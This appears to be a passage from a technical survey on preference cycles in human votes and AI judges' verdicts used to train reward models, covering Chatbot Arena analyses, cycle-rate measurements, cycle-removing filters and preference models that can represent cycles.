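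This is good evidence that random error does not explain every cycle. The evidence against shifting rankings is weaker, because it depends on how strength of preference affects speed. On Mondays the academic ranks A first and C last, so she should choose A over C quickly. On the other two days she prefers C to A, but less strongly, so those choices should be slower, and the test would not determine which she prefers. But if she answered equally quickly every day, she would choose C more often than A within every time limit. The same pattern would hold for the other two pairs, and the test would classify her preferences as cyclic.

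The method also can't distinguish a considered preference from a quick, superficial one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that their participants weren't inattentive, because distraction usually makes people slower and the results were the same in both halves of a session. But an inattentive judge of AI responses may glance at the formatting and choose at once. Those choices would be fast and stable, and any cycles they formed would pass the test even if the judge would reject them on reflection.

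Some cycles may persist even after people reflect on their choices. Suppose three lotteries have equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of paying more than the third, and so does the third of paying more than the first. Someone who always wants the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle without making any mistake. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) tested lotteries designed on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has since argued that shifting preferences combined with errors could also explain those results.

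Together, the experiments make it likely that a minority of people have stable cyclic preferences over some gambles. But the experiments are a poor guide to how often people's judgments of text are cyclic, because the researchers chose the gambles to produce cycles. Tversky wrote that his experiments did not address whether preferences are transitive in general. Hui and Berberich's *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* reports much more consistent results from a more ordinary task. Online workers judged which of two documents better answered a search query, and the workers' combined judgments were transitive at least 96% of the time.

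### Better judgments

If cycles arise mainly because judges miss differences between responses, the obvious remedy is to give judges more time, more information or help from an AI system that points out errors. Xing argues that a few careful comparisons can be more useful than many hasty ones. Choosing more informative pairs of responses can't replace these measures, because it doesn't make judges more likely to notice how the responses differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fact-checking and expert judges where people are likely to prefer a fluent wrong answer.

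Another remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) describes a judge who prefers one sentence to a second and the second to a third because of their grammar, but prefers the third to the first because it is more fluent. The judge has switched criteria, which is easy to do when the instructions ask only for the better response overall. If the judge compared grammar and fluency separately, each set of answers could be consistent. The developer would then have to decide how much each criterion matters, which the judges previously decided themselves. Dividing up the question may not always help, either. AI judges were more consistent when they considered checklist items separately, but *Holistic versus analytical processing preference transitivity* reports that people choosing products were more consistent when they thought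 about who would like each product than when they thought about its features.

Developers can also record the circumstances of each judgment. A reward model trained on all the academic's choices has to fit a cycle, but one that is also given the day of the week doesn't, because she has a simple ranking on each day. Developers could likewise fit separate scores for programmers and beginners, or for people who want advice and people who want reassurance. Regenwetter and colleagues' explanation is useful here only if developers can find out what makes the rankings shift, because the academic's pooled choices still contain a cycle even if she is consistent.

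Discarding unreliable data is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent judges from two datasets, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The result therefore depends heavily on whose answers developers keep, and the change doesn't show which result is closer to people's values. Filtering cycles out of an AI judge's verdicts carries a similar risk, since it removes real cycles along with mistaken ones.

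### When careful judges disagree

None of this applies to Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose views are clear and consistent and would not change if they had more time. The limited-attention model assumes that each response has one true value, which judges perceive more or less accurately. A response has no single true value for people who want different things, so better judging cannot reveal one. Scoring the responses separately for each person would describe all three people's preferences correctly, but a developer who has to give them all the same answer would still face the cycle.

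Careless judging can even make a cycle of this kind look smaller than it is. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each read the answers properly only half the time and guessed the rest of the time, the majorities would be 58% instead of 67%. Reading properly every time would double the margins over 50%. A cycle caused by missed differences should instead shrink as judging improves, so an experiment that varied the time and help available to judges could distinguish the two kinds of cycle. Xing proposes such experiments as future work.

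## How large the cycles are in human votes

Whether the cycles in people's votes are genuine or mistaken matters only if they are large enough to affect training. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. A single score per model predicts these votes very well, though noise can't fully explain the small remaining error. But these votes compare models across many prompts, while training compares responses to the same prompt. Nobody seems to have published how often people's votes on several text responses to one prompt form a cycle.

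### A small excess over noise

Xing started with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, then left out ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models still connected by comparisons had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 models without a loop takes 31 pairs, so each of the other 43 pairs closes a loop. If every model has a single score, the log-odds around each loop should sum to zero.

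The cyclic share of the log-odds was 4.2%. Some of this must be noise, because a pair with a few hundred votes will rarely split exactly as the scores predict, and the random errors don't cancel around loops. Xing estimated the contribution of noise with a method called a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit one Bradley-Terry score per model to the real votes.
2. Use these scores to simulate new votes, with the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data.
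3. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat the simulation 2,000 times.

The simulated votes come from scores, so any cyclic part in them is noise. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result (p = 0.007).

The excess is therefore probably real but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that scores lose 0.0013 bits per comparison, about one sixtieth of the loss for the ankle votes. Since the loss is roughly one eighth of the average squared cyclic part, a typical cyclic part is about 0.09 in log-odds, or two percentage points for a win rate near 50%. In a pure cycle of this size, each majority would be 52 to 48. However, the test doesn't show that any majority cycles exist, because every departure from Bradley-Terry adds to the cyclic share.

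The excess remained significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). The evidence for it was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06), and the excess was not significant when the analysis included pairs with few votes. It was largest on coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% from noise) and absent on mathematical prompts, but there were too few votes on each type of prompt for a reliable test.

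Xing cautions that the votes combine many prompts and people, which can produce a cyclic part even if nobody's attention is limited. Xing also notes that the analysis covers only the pairs of models that the website showed, so other pairs might give a different result.

### Near-copies

At least one departure from Bradley-Terry in Arena votes involves no cycle. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that when two models are closely related, the higher-scoring one wins more often than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B is a larger model from the same generation as Llama 3 8B. Their results against other models imply that the larger one should win 60.3% of the decisive votes between the two, but it won 64.7% of 7,797.

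To measure this effect, they multiplied the difference in scores by a number k that depends on how two models are related:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j),

where s_i and s_j are the scores, and k is 1 for unrelated models. The estimates come from 1.14 million decisive votes:

| Relation between the models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
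| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. A later set of votes on newer models gave smaller multipliers for versions and sizes (1.24 and 1.15) and a slightly larger one for other models from the same laboratory (1.17).

These multipliers violate Bradley-Terry but don't create a cycle, because a positive k never changes which model is ahead. Suppose an old version of a model has a score of 0, a competitor 0.2, and the new version 0.4. The new version beats the competitor with 55% of the votes, and the competitor beats the old version by the same margin. Bradley-Terry predicts that the new version will get 60% against the old one, but with the multiplier it gets 63%. The majorities still give a consistent ranking, but the log-odds no longer sum to zero around the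 loop, and the cyclic share is about 2%.

Pairs like this may account for some of the excess that Xing found, but probably not much. About 89% of Arena votes are between unrelated models, and by a rough calculation the multipliers improve the overall fit by only 0.0001 bits per vote. Even with the multipliers, the results vary more from pair to pair than sampling noise would explain. This extra variation is about 0.001 bits per vote in both sets of votes, close to Xing's estimate. It could include cycles, but also changes in the models, prompts or voters over time.

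### Conflict with the attention account

The theory that limited attention distorts votes predicts votes closer to 50–50 when the difference between two answers is hard to notice. Versions of one model write answers with similar wording and formatting, so their differences should be hard to notice, but the votes between them are more lopsided than expected.

Bakshi and colleagues explain the pattern with an older idea from choice theory, in which each vote depends on a model's general quality plus a random part that varies from one occasion to the next. Two versions of a model share many habits, so much of the random part is the same for both and cancels when people compare them. The difference in quality then decides more of the votes. If unrelated models share none of their random parts, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 between the random parts of two versions.

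Ties partly reconcile the two accounts. People called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Judges who missed the difference may have called a tie, leaving decisive votes mostly to those who noticed it. But leaving out ties can't explain the whole effect, because the multiplier for versions was still 1.21 in an analysis that modelled ties explicitly and 1.19 when ties counted as half wins.

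The attention account could also be consistent with the result if similar answers make the remaining differences easier to find. Xing's model allows this because the attention given to each pair can take any non-negative value. But the theory would then need another way to predict which votes understate a real difference. The data here also don't reproduce Xing's tentative evidence from coding prompts, since the multipliers were slightly smaller on coding prompts than on others.

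Arena votes can't show why near-copies get more decisive results. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between voters could produce the same pattern. If some people like the style that two versions share and others dislike it, their disagreement would affect both versions' results against other models but cancel out when the two are compared with each other.

### Predicting votes with models that allow cycles

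If cycles were an important part of Arena votes, a statistical model that can represent them should predict new votes better than scores do. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on a random fifth of the votes, on pairs of models left out of the fitting, and on votes cast later.

They tested the preference model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which gives each language model a vector and can represent cycles. They also tested two methods that let the decisiveness of votes vary between pairs. One of them, from *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), estimates how much the random parts of different models' results vary together. Both of these methods can depart from Bradley-Terry, but the majorities they predict always follow a ranking.

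None of the three reduced prediction loss by more than 0.0002 nats per vote compared with plain Bradley-Terry scores (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss with plain scores was about 1.05 nats, so the improvement was at most 0.02%. On pairs missing from the fitting data, all three did worse than plain scores. A correction with six extra parameters, based on how the models are related, gained about 0.001 nats both on random votes and on those missing pairs. Nearly all of its gain on random votes came from better predictions of ties.

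These tests don't rule out small cycles. Xing's estimate of 0.0013 bits equals about 0.0009 nats, so even a perfect method could gain only about that much per decisive vote. The method that allows cycles also has to estimate four numbers for each language model from noisy votes, and errors in those numbers can outweigh a small but real improvement. The results still make large, stable cycles among Arena models unlikely.

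### The 77% figure

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Arena votes, reports that Bradley-Terry preserves transitivity in 77.29% of trios among 57 models. This figure does not measure how common cycles are, so the other 23% of trios cannot be assumed to be cycles.

For every case in which model i beat j by majority and j beat k, Daynauth and colleagues checked whether the final ranking put the three models in that order. A ranking can fail this check even without a cycle, when i also beats k, as in Xing's example of a wrong ranking. On the same votes, three other rating methods preserved the order of between 51% and 68% of the trios. These percentages are not cycle rates, because the number of cycles in the votes doesn't depend on the ranking method.

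They also counted the cycles directly and found 393 among the 57 Arena models. Those models form 29,260 possible trios, so about 1.3% were cyclic if every pair of models met. If some pairs never met, the cyclic share of the testable trios was larger. Random results would make a quarter of the trios cyclic. With every pair compared, the 393 cycles could explain at most four of the 23 percentage points.

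Even this count includes cycles that come from noise, because any majority qualifies, however narrow. In their second dataset, which had 11 models and only about 50 votes per pair, 19 of the 165 trios (12%) were cyclic. Noise probably explains much of this higher rate.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, tested whether Arena votes contain a ranking at all. One score per model explained 79.8% of the variation in results among eight LLaMA-family models, compared with an average of 26.4% for random results. This is strong evidence of a ranking, but the other 20% should not be read as the share due to cycles. The analysis treats each language's votes as separate results, so disagreement between languages adds to the unexplained part. In the same analysis of just two models, which can't form a cycle, one score per model left 24% unexplained.

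### From models to responses

All of these results compare models, whereas a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. Combining votes across prompts can create a cycle that none of the prompts contains, just as pooling the academic's choices of meeting place across days did. For example, everyone might rank three models A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on essays, and C, A, B on requests for advice.

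Combining votes can also hide cycles. Suppose the three models' responses form a two-to-one cycle on every prompt. On half the prompts, A's response beats B's, B's beats C's and C's beats A's, while on the other half all three results are reversed. Over all the prompts, every pair of models ties, so the combined votes show no cycle. A cycle would show up only if it ran mostly in one direction, for example because one model was always brief, another always thorough and the third always cautious. The small cyclic part in Arena votes is therefore weak evidence that cycles among responses are small.

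Bakshi and colleagues got different results at the two levels when they used AI judges to test another prediction of single scores, that adding a third answer should not change the odds between the first two. A third answer that nearly copied one of the others took votes mainly from that answer. The log-odds shifted by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when they combined choices over all prompts, but by an average of only 0.03, with an interval that included zero, when they compared choices within each prompt. Part of the apparent effect may therefore have come from combining prompts.

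They could not make the same comparison with Arena's human votes, because each prompt gets only one vote. Instead, they sorted the prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic. The multipliers for related models did not shrink. However, prompts on the same topic can differ greatly, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from combining prompts.

### Human votes on several responses to one prompt

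Measuring Condorcet cycles among responses requires several people to rank at least three responses to the same prompt or compare them in pairs. Several public datasets meet some of these requirements, but no one has calculated a cycle rate for chatbot responses from any of them.

In PRISM, 1,396 people wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Only the person who wrote the prompt rated the answers, so there are no majorities to examine. One person's ratings can't form a cycle, because each answer gets a single number.

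MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each with four judges. Four votes are too few to establish a majority, since about 6% of trios of answers would show a cycle of clear majorities even if judges voted at random.

A 2020 dataset with many summaries of each text contains, after some exclusions, 177,467 human comparisons on 21,462 texts, or about eight per text. This is too few to measure the majority on each pair, and Bakshi and colleagues do not report a cycle rate for it. They used the dataset to look for the near-copy effect between two summaries from the same policy, the comparison closest to RLHF. The multiplier was 1.17 in the full dataset but only 1.02 and 1.08 when they analysed its two parts separately, and they consider the result inconclusive.

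The Community Alignment dataset comes closer. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from people in five countries, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 sets of responses. But each person chose only a favourite from four responses, which usually isn't enough to work out the majority for each pair. If Ana, Ben and Chloe named only their favourite ankle answers, A, B and C would get one vote each, whether Chloe ranked the answers C, A, B or C, B, A. With the second ranking, B would beat both other answers, and there would be no cycle.

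Zhang and colleagues also found that the responses people are given to compare can hide disagreement. When a model wrote four responses independently, an average of 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. This rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. If all the responses express similar values, people who want something different can't show it in their votes. A low cycle rate among ordinary samples might therefore not apply to a more varied set, though it would still be relevant to current training, which mostly compares ordinary samples.

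Some papers use "cyclic" datasets, but the researchers constructed the cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* started with responses rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It selected trios in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on one of the qualities. Huang and colleagues built their test data in a similar way. These datasets can show whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but not how often people's preferences form one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a large set of human preferences between long answers and tests trios of answers for transitivity, but the rates it gives are for AI judges.

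The closest match to the required design is *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which professional designers compared every pair of four AI-generated images for the same prompt. Five designers judged each prompt on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. The share of prompts with a majority cycle was no higher on any criterion than the 21.1% expected from random rankings. With only five judges, chance can produce many cycles, so this result doesn't show how common cycles would be in a larger group.

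None of the 3,600 sets of choices by individual designers contained a cycle. This may partly be due to the procedure, in which the designers kept comparing images until they had settled on a ranking.

For text, the nearest equivalent is Hui and Berberich's study of search results, in which few trios of documents violated transitivity (at most 9% for any single query). When workers could also declare a tie, 25% of trios violated it. The additional violations came from cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie, which is not a preference cycle. Search results are an easier case than chatbot answers, because people probably agree more about whether a document answers a query than about which style of advice they prefer.

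### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure cycles among responses directly. For each prompt, they would choose three responses and ask a large group of people to compare all three pairs. They would randomise the order and hide the models' names. If the same people judged every pair, the researchers could distinguish majority cycles from cycles in one person's choices. They could also repeat some comparisons on another day to see how much of the inconsistency was noise.

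The researchers would need to choose the trios before seeing any votes. Otherwise they could search through many responses until they found a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that a small panel's votes almost certainly contain one if the list of responses is long enough. The researchers should also test both trios of ordinary samples from one model, which are what training compares, and trios of responses chosen to differ in style or values.

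The number of votes needed to detect a cycle depends on how large its majorities are. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 55% of the votes. A lower bound from Xing implies that any method needs at least 81 votes to identify the winner of one of these pairs with at most a 5% chance of error. A practical test for the cycle needs many more, because all three majorities have to be clear at once. The table shows roughly how many votes would give an 80% chance that all three are statistically significant, using a one-sided 5% test for each pair.

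| Majorities in the cycle | Votes per pair | Votes for the trio |
|---|---|---|
| 67–33 | 80 | 250 |
| 60–40 | 240 | 710 |
| 55–45 | 960 | 2,900 |
| 52–48 | 6,000 | 18,000 |

About 260 votes per pair would be enough to show that the log-odds of a 55–45 cycle do not sum to zero. That would show that Bradley-Terry fails, as in the Arena analysis, but not that the majorities form a cycle. Collecting 18,000 votes to confirm a 52–48 cycle isn't worthwhile, because ignoring one lowers the win rate against the strongest alternative by at most two percentage points.

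To estimate how common 55–45 cycles are, researchers would need many prompts. A hundred trios would require about 290,000 votes, somewhat more than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment and about a sixth of the votes in the main Arena dataset. If five of the hundred trios were cyclic, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. A smaller study could collect fewer votes on each of many prompts and subtract the expected noise, as Xing did. It would measure the average cyclic part within prompts but could not show which trios were cyclic.

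Zhang and colleagues have already surveyed enough people for such a study. In a separate part of their research, 15,000 people each saw 20 of 60 prompts, so about 5,000 people saw the same four responses to each prompt. They chose only their favourite, but rankings of all four would have been enough to detect a 55–45 cycle on every prompt. The responses were less suitable, because three of the four represented the two ends and the middle of a single scale of values. This makes majority cycles unlikely, as it does when voters choose among parties on a line from left to right.

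## How large the cycles are in AI judges' verdicts

AI judges now supply many of the comparisons that developers train models on, so cycles in the judges' verdicts could affect a model even if people's preferences contained none. Published cycle rates range from well under 1% to 68%, mainly because researchers count different things. Strict cycles among three responses seem to occur in a few percent of cases at most. In the one experiment that checked, nearly all such cycles involved a verdict that changed when the judge saw the two responses in the opposite order.

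### Non-transitivity in AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. The judge read two models' answers to a prompt and named the better one. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave to each name, rather than a simple vote. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the four results.

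The researchers treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes, and 14 of these fit no ranking. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. They also repeated the count without ties, so that only cycles counted as inconsistent. The table gives the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts for four sets of models.

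| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

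The models in the first row differ widely in quality, while those in the last row are closely matched. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, models closer in quality produced more cycles, but the highest count was only 23 of 805 prompts. Cycles could be more common in training, which usually compares several responses from one policy, because those responses may be more alike than answers from different models.

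Most of these cycles depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. For the closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts, and only one of the 23 cycles occurred on those prompts. In the other 22, the judge's choice for at least one pair depended on which answer came first.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was far more sensitive to order, with at least one such pair on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging the two orders gives many near-ties, which explains its high rates when ties count, but it produced no more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that once the effect of order cancels out, other fixed biases decide the result, such as a preference for long answers, and a fixed bias of this kind does not produce cycles.

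Changing the instructions did not reduce the number of cycles. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist left it at 23. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first made its choices less sensitive to the order in which the answers were shown, but raised the number of cycles to 47. One possible reason is that writing an argument makes a judge nearly certain. If it then reaches opposite conclusions in the two orders, its verdicts average to almost exactly one half, and a tiny difference decides the winner.

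### Rankings that depend on the baseline

AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

The rankings changed with the baseline because the size of a model's lead depended on its opponent. Cycles between models weren't the cause, since the judge's preferences among the 20 models, averaged over all the prompts, contained no majority cycle. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. The two therefore tie if GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher if Claude 3 Opus is. A baseline can even reverse a majority. In Xing's example of a wrong ranking, A beats B, but B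 ranks above A by 88% to 60% when C is the baseline.

One cycle between models appeared when the researchers used a single verdict per comparison, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. The cycle disappeared when they averaged the verdicts over both orders.

To address the unstable rankings, they propose a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the results into scores. They compared its ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The correlations they report imply that standard AlpacaEval ordered 35 of the 190 model pairs differently from the human votes, while the round robin ordered 30 differently. Correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers reduced these numbers to 17 and 13, a larger improvement than the tournament gave.

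Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a cycle, so the tournament's benefit must come from averaging over many opponents. But it requires many comparisons, because a new model has to play every model already in the ranking. The researchers got almost the same accuracy by matching each new model with opponents of similar estimated strength, much as in a binary search. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 then takes about five opponents instead of 20.

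### Why the reported rates differ

Two other papers report much higher figures. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in 5.0% of prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who proved the theorem about reward scores.) *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-transitivity of 68% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. The table compares the two papers' methods with those used on AlpacaEval.

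| | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| What they count | Prompts with inconsistent verdicts | Prompts with any cycle | Responses caught in a loop |
| What is a tie | An average near 50% | The judge declares one | The verdict changes with the order |
| Effect of a tie | Can make a prompt inconsistent | Removes the comparison | Can help to close a loop |
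| Order of presentation | Both, averaged | Not specified | Both |
| Reported rate | 4.0–8.4% (0.2–2.9% without ties) | 5.0–8.2% | 68% |
| Rate for random verdicts without ties | 25% | 62.5% | 96% |

The bottom row shows how strongly the number of responses affects the result. Four responses contain four trios, so a cycle has more chances to occur than with three responses. Without ties, four responses with a cycle always contain one or two cyclic trios, so a rate of 5.0% to 8.2% of prompts means that 1.3% to 4.1% of trios are cyclic. This is close to the 0.2% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo.

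The 68% is the share of responses that belong to some loop, and one verdict can put many responses in a loop. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on down to the last, which beats the first. All seven are in a loop, so the share is 100%, although 20 of the 21 verdicts fit the ranking and only 5 of the 35 trios are cyclic.

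The measure in this example would still be 100% without a strict cycle if the judge merely gave different answers in the two orders when comparing the first and last responses. This is because Yu and colleagues drew an arrow in both directions between two responses when the verdict changed with the order of presentation. They left out loops made up entirely of ties, but kept loops that mixed ties with clear preferences. Qwen2.5-Max also wrote a short explanation before each verdict, a practice that increased inconsistency in the AlpacaEval tests. The 68% is good evidence that the judge's verdicts often fail to give a complete ranking of seven answers, but it can't be converted into a rate of preference cycles.

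Instructions about ties also affect how often a judge's verdicts form cycles. Liu and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-32B with four sets of instructions. Its verdicts formed cycles on 5.7% to 6.7% of prompts with three of the sets, but on only 2.3% with the fourth, which told it to call a tie whenever it was in doubt. Its accuracy was also lower with the fourth set, at 77% compared with 82% to 86% for the others.

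### Removing cycles from the data

Both papers treat cycles as a fault to remove. Liu and colleagues assume that most cycles come from random errors, so that verdicts which fit together can outvote the mistaken ones. For each prompt, their method, topological consensus rewards, works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses.
2. A quick procedure looks for a ranking that contradicts as few verdicts as possible.
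3. The method discards the verdicts that contradict this ranking.
4. Each response's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the verdicts that remain.

In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts that the method discarded were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations assumed a true ranking and independent random errors, so they don't show that real cycles are mistakes. With a cycle among three equally matched responses, the method has to discard one of three verdicts that are equally likely to be wrong. For the ankle answers, it might keep A over B and B over C, which would give A a reward of 1, B 0 and C −1, while plain win rates would give all three the same reward.

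The researchers trained Qwen3-14B five times with each of several rewards and tested the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The model scored 52.9% with their method, 51.6% with plain win rates, and 51.6% when they discarded a random verdict from each cycle. It scored 52.5% when the reward was the score part of the decomposition that separates scores from cycles. When the judge compares every pair, this reward is proportional to wins minus losses, and training rescales the rewards for each prompt, so it should have almost the same effect as plain win rates, apart from the treatment of ties. Since these two nearly identical rewards differed by 0.9 points, the new method's 1.3-point advantage over plain win rates is weak evidence that removing cycles helps.

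Most of a judge's errors don't create cycles. With one set of instructions, Qwen3-32B picked the better answer in 86% of comparisons. If the other 14% were independent errors spread evenly over all the pairs, about a third of prompts would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. Many of the judge's mistakes must therefore be consistent with one another, and a method that looks for cycles can't find them.

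Yu and colleagues filtered the data used to train judges. They collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts on answers from 14 models and looked for loops. Within each loop, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded every verdict that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full or the filtered data and tested it on answers from seven other models.

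Filtering reduced the share of responses in loops from 64.3% to 50.5%. Discarding a random fifth of the data had little effect, so the reduction depended on which verdicts were removed. But the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The filter also removes many verdicts that depend on the order of presentation, which help create loops under this measure. Much of the reduction in loops may therefore come from making the judge less sensitive to order rather than better at predicting what people like.

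The later conference version, *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds a check by human annotators. They agreed with one another on 34.4% of the pairs the filter discarded and 52.6% of the pairs it kept. The AI judge agreed with people on 51.2% of the discarded pairs and 80.6% of the kept pairs. This suggests that many of the loops contain unclear cases, where the judge does little better than guessing.

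But people also disagree when each has a clear preference, as with the ankle answers, so the filter may remove real Condorcet cycles. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to ask the same annotators about the same pairs again and see whether each person repeated their earlier answer.

### Several orderings in one model

Random errors should average out if a judge repeats each comparison many times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies that did not average out. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with four wordings and with the two items in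 both orders.

They then tested strong stochastic transitivity, which choices can violate without forming a cycle. In nearly every case, the violations were larger than sampling error would produce around a single ordering. This held when they analysed each wording and order separately. Some violations were cycles, however. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

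Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent orderings, like the academic whose preferred meeting place depends on the day. In their statistical model, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

Σ_k π_k × [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

Each k is one ordering, π_k is how often the model uses it, and θ_ik is item i's score under that ordering. The term α_k is the chance that the model picks at random. With a single ordering and no random picks, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

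To check whether the extra orderings were fitting noise, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted them at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The number of orderings needed varied a lot between models. On the moral dilemmas, it was one for Google's Gemma 4 31B and the equivalent of almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

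On questions of fact, the orderings in a mixture can reflect persistent errors about particular items rather than different values. For example, on city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering placed Denver 41st out of 50 cities, but two other orderings with a combined weight of 41% placed it third.

The result is evidence against treating every inconsistency as random error, but it doesn't rule out preferences that are themselves cyclic. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single orderings, not with a model that represents cycles directly, and they didn't test chatbot responses. If AI judges switch between orderings when they compare responses, repeating each comparison would measure the cycle more accurately but wouldn't remove it.

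### Do models that allow cycles predict better?

Researchers have also compared reward models with preference models that can represent cycles. The best-known of these is the General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. It gives each response a vector, and in the simplest version the vector has two numbers. For responses with vectors (a, b) and (a′, b′), the log-odds that the first beats the second are

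a × b′ − b × a′.

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result, as it should. If both vectors have length 1, the result is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If three such vectors are a third of a turn apart, each response therefore beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, which means about 70% of the votes. The network processes each response once to produce its vector, whereas a preference model that takes two responses together has to process every pair.

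The same formula can represent an ordinary ranking. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the log-odds are r − r′, which is the Bradley-Terry model. A better fit from the General Preference Model therefore doesn't show that the data contain cycles.

The two-number version has a gap, however. It cannot represent three responses in a cycle together with a fourth that beats them all, because no point on a circle has all three less than half a turn ahead of it. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors solve this problem for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which they fail. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a separate score, so the fourth response can win by having a high one. With two-number vectors, the log-odds are

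r(y) − r(y′) + g(x) × sin(angle from y to y′),

where g(x) is a gate, a part of the network that reads the prompt and decides how much weight the second term gets.

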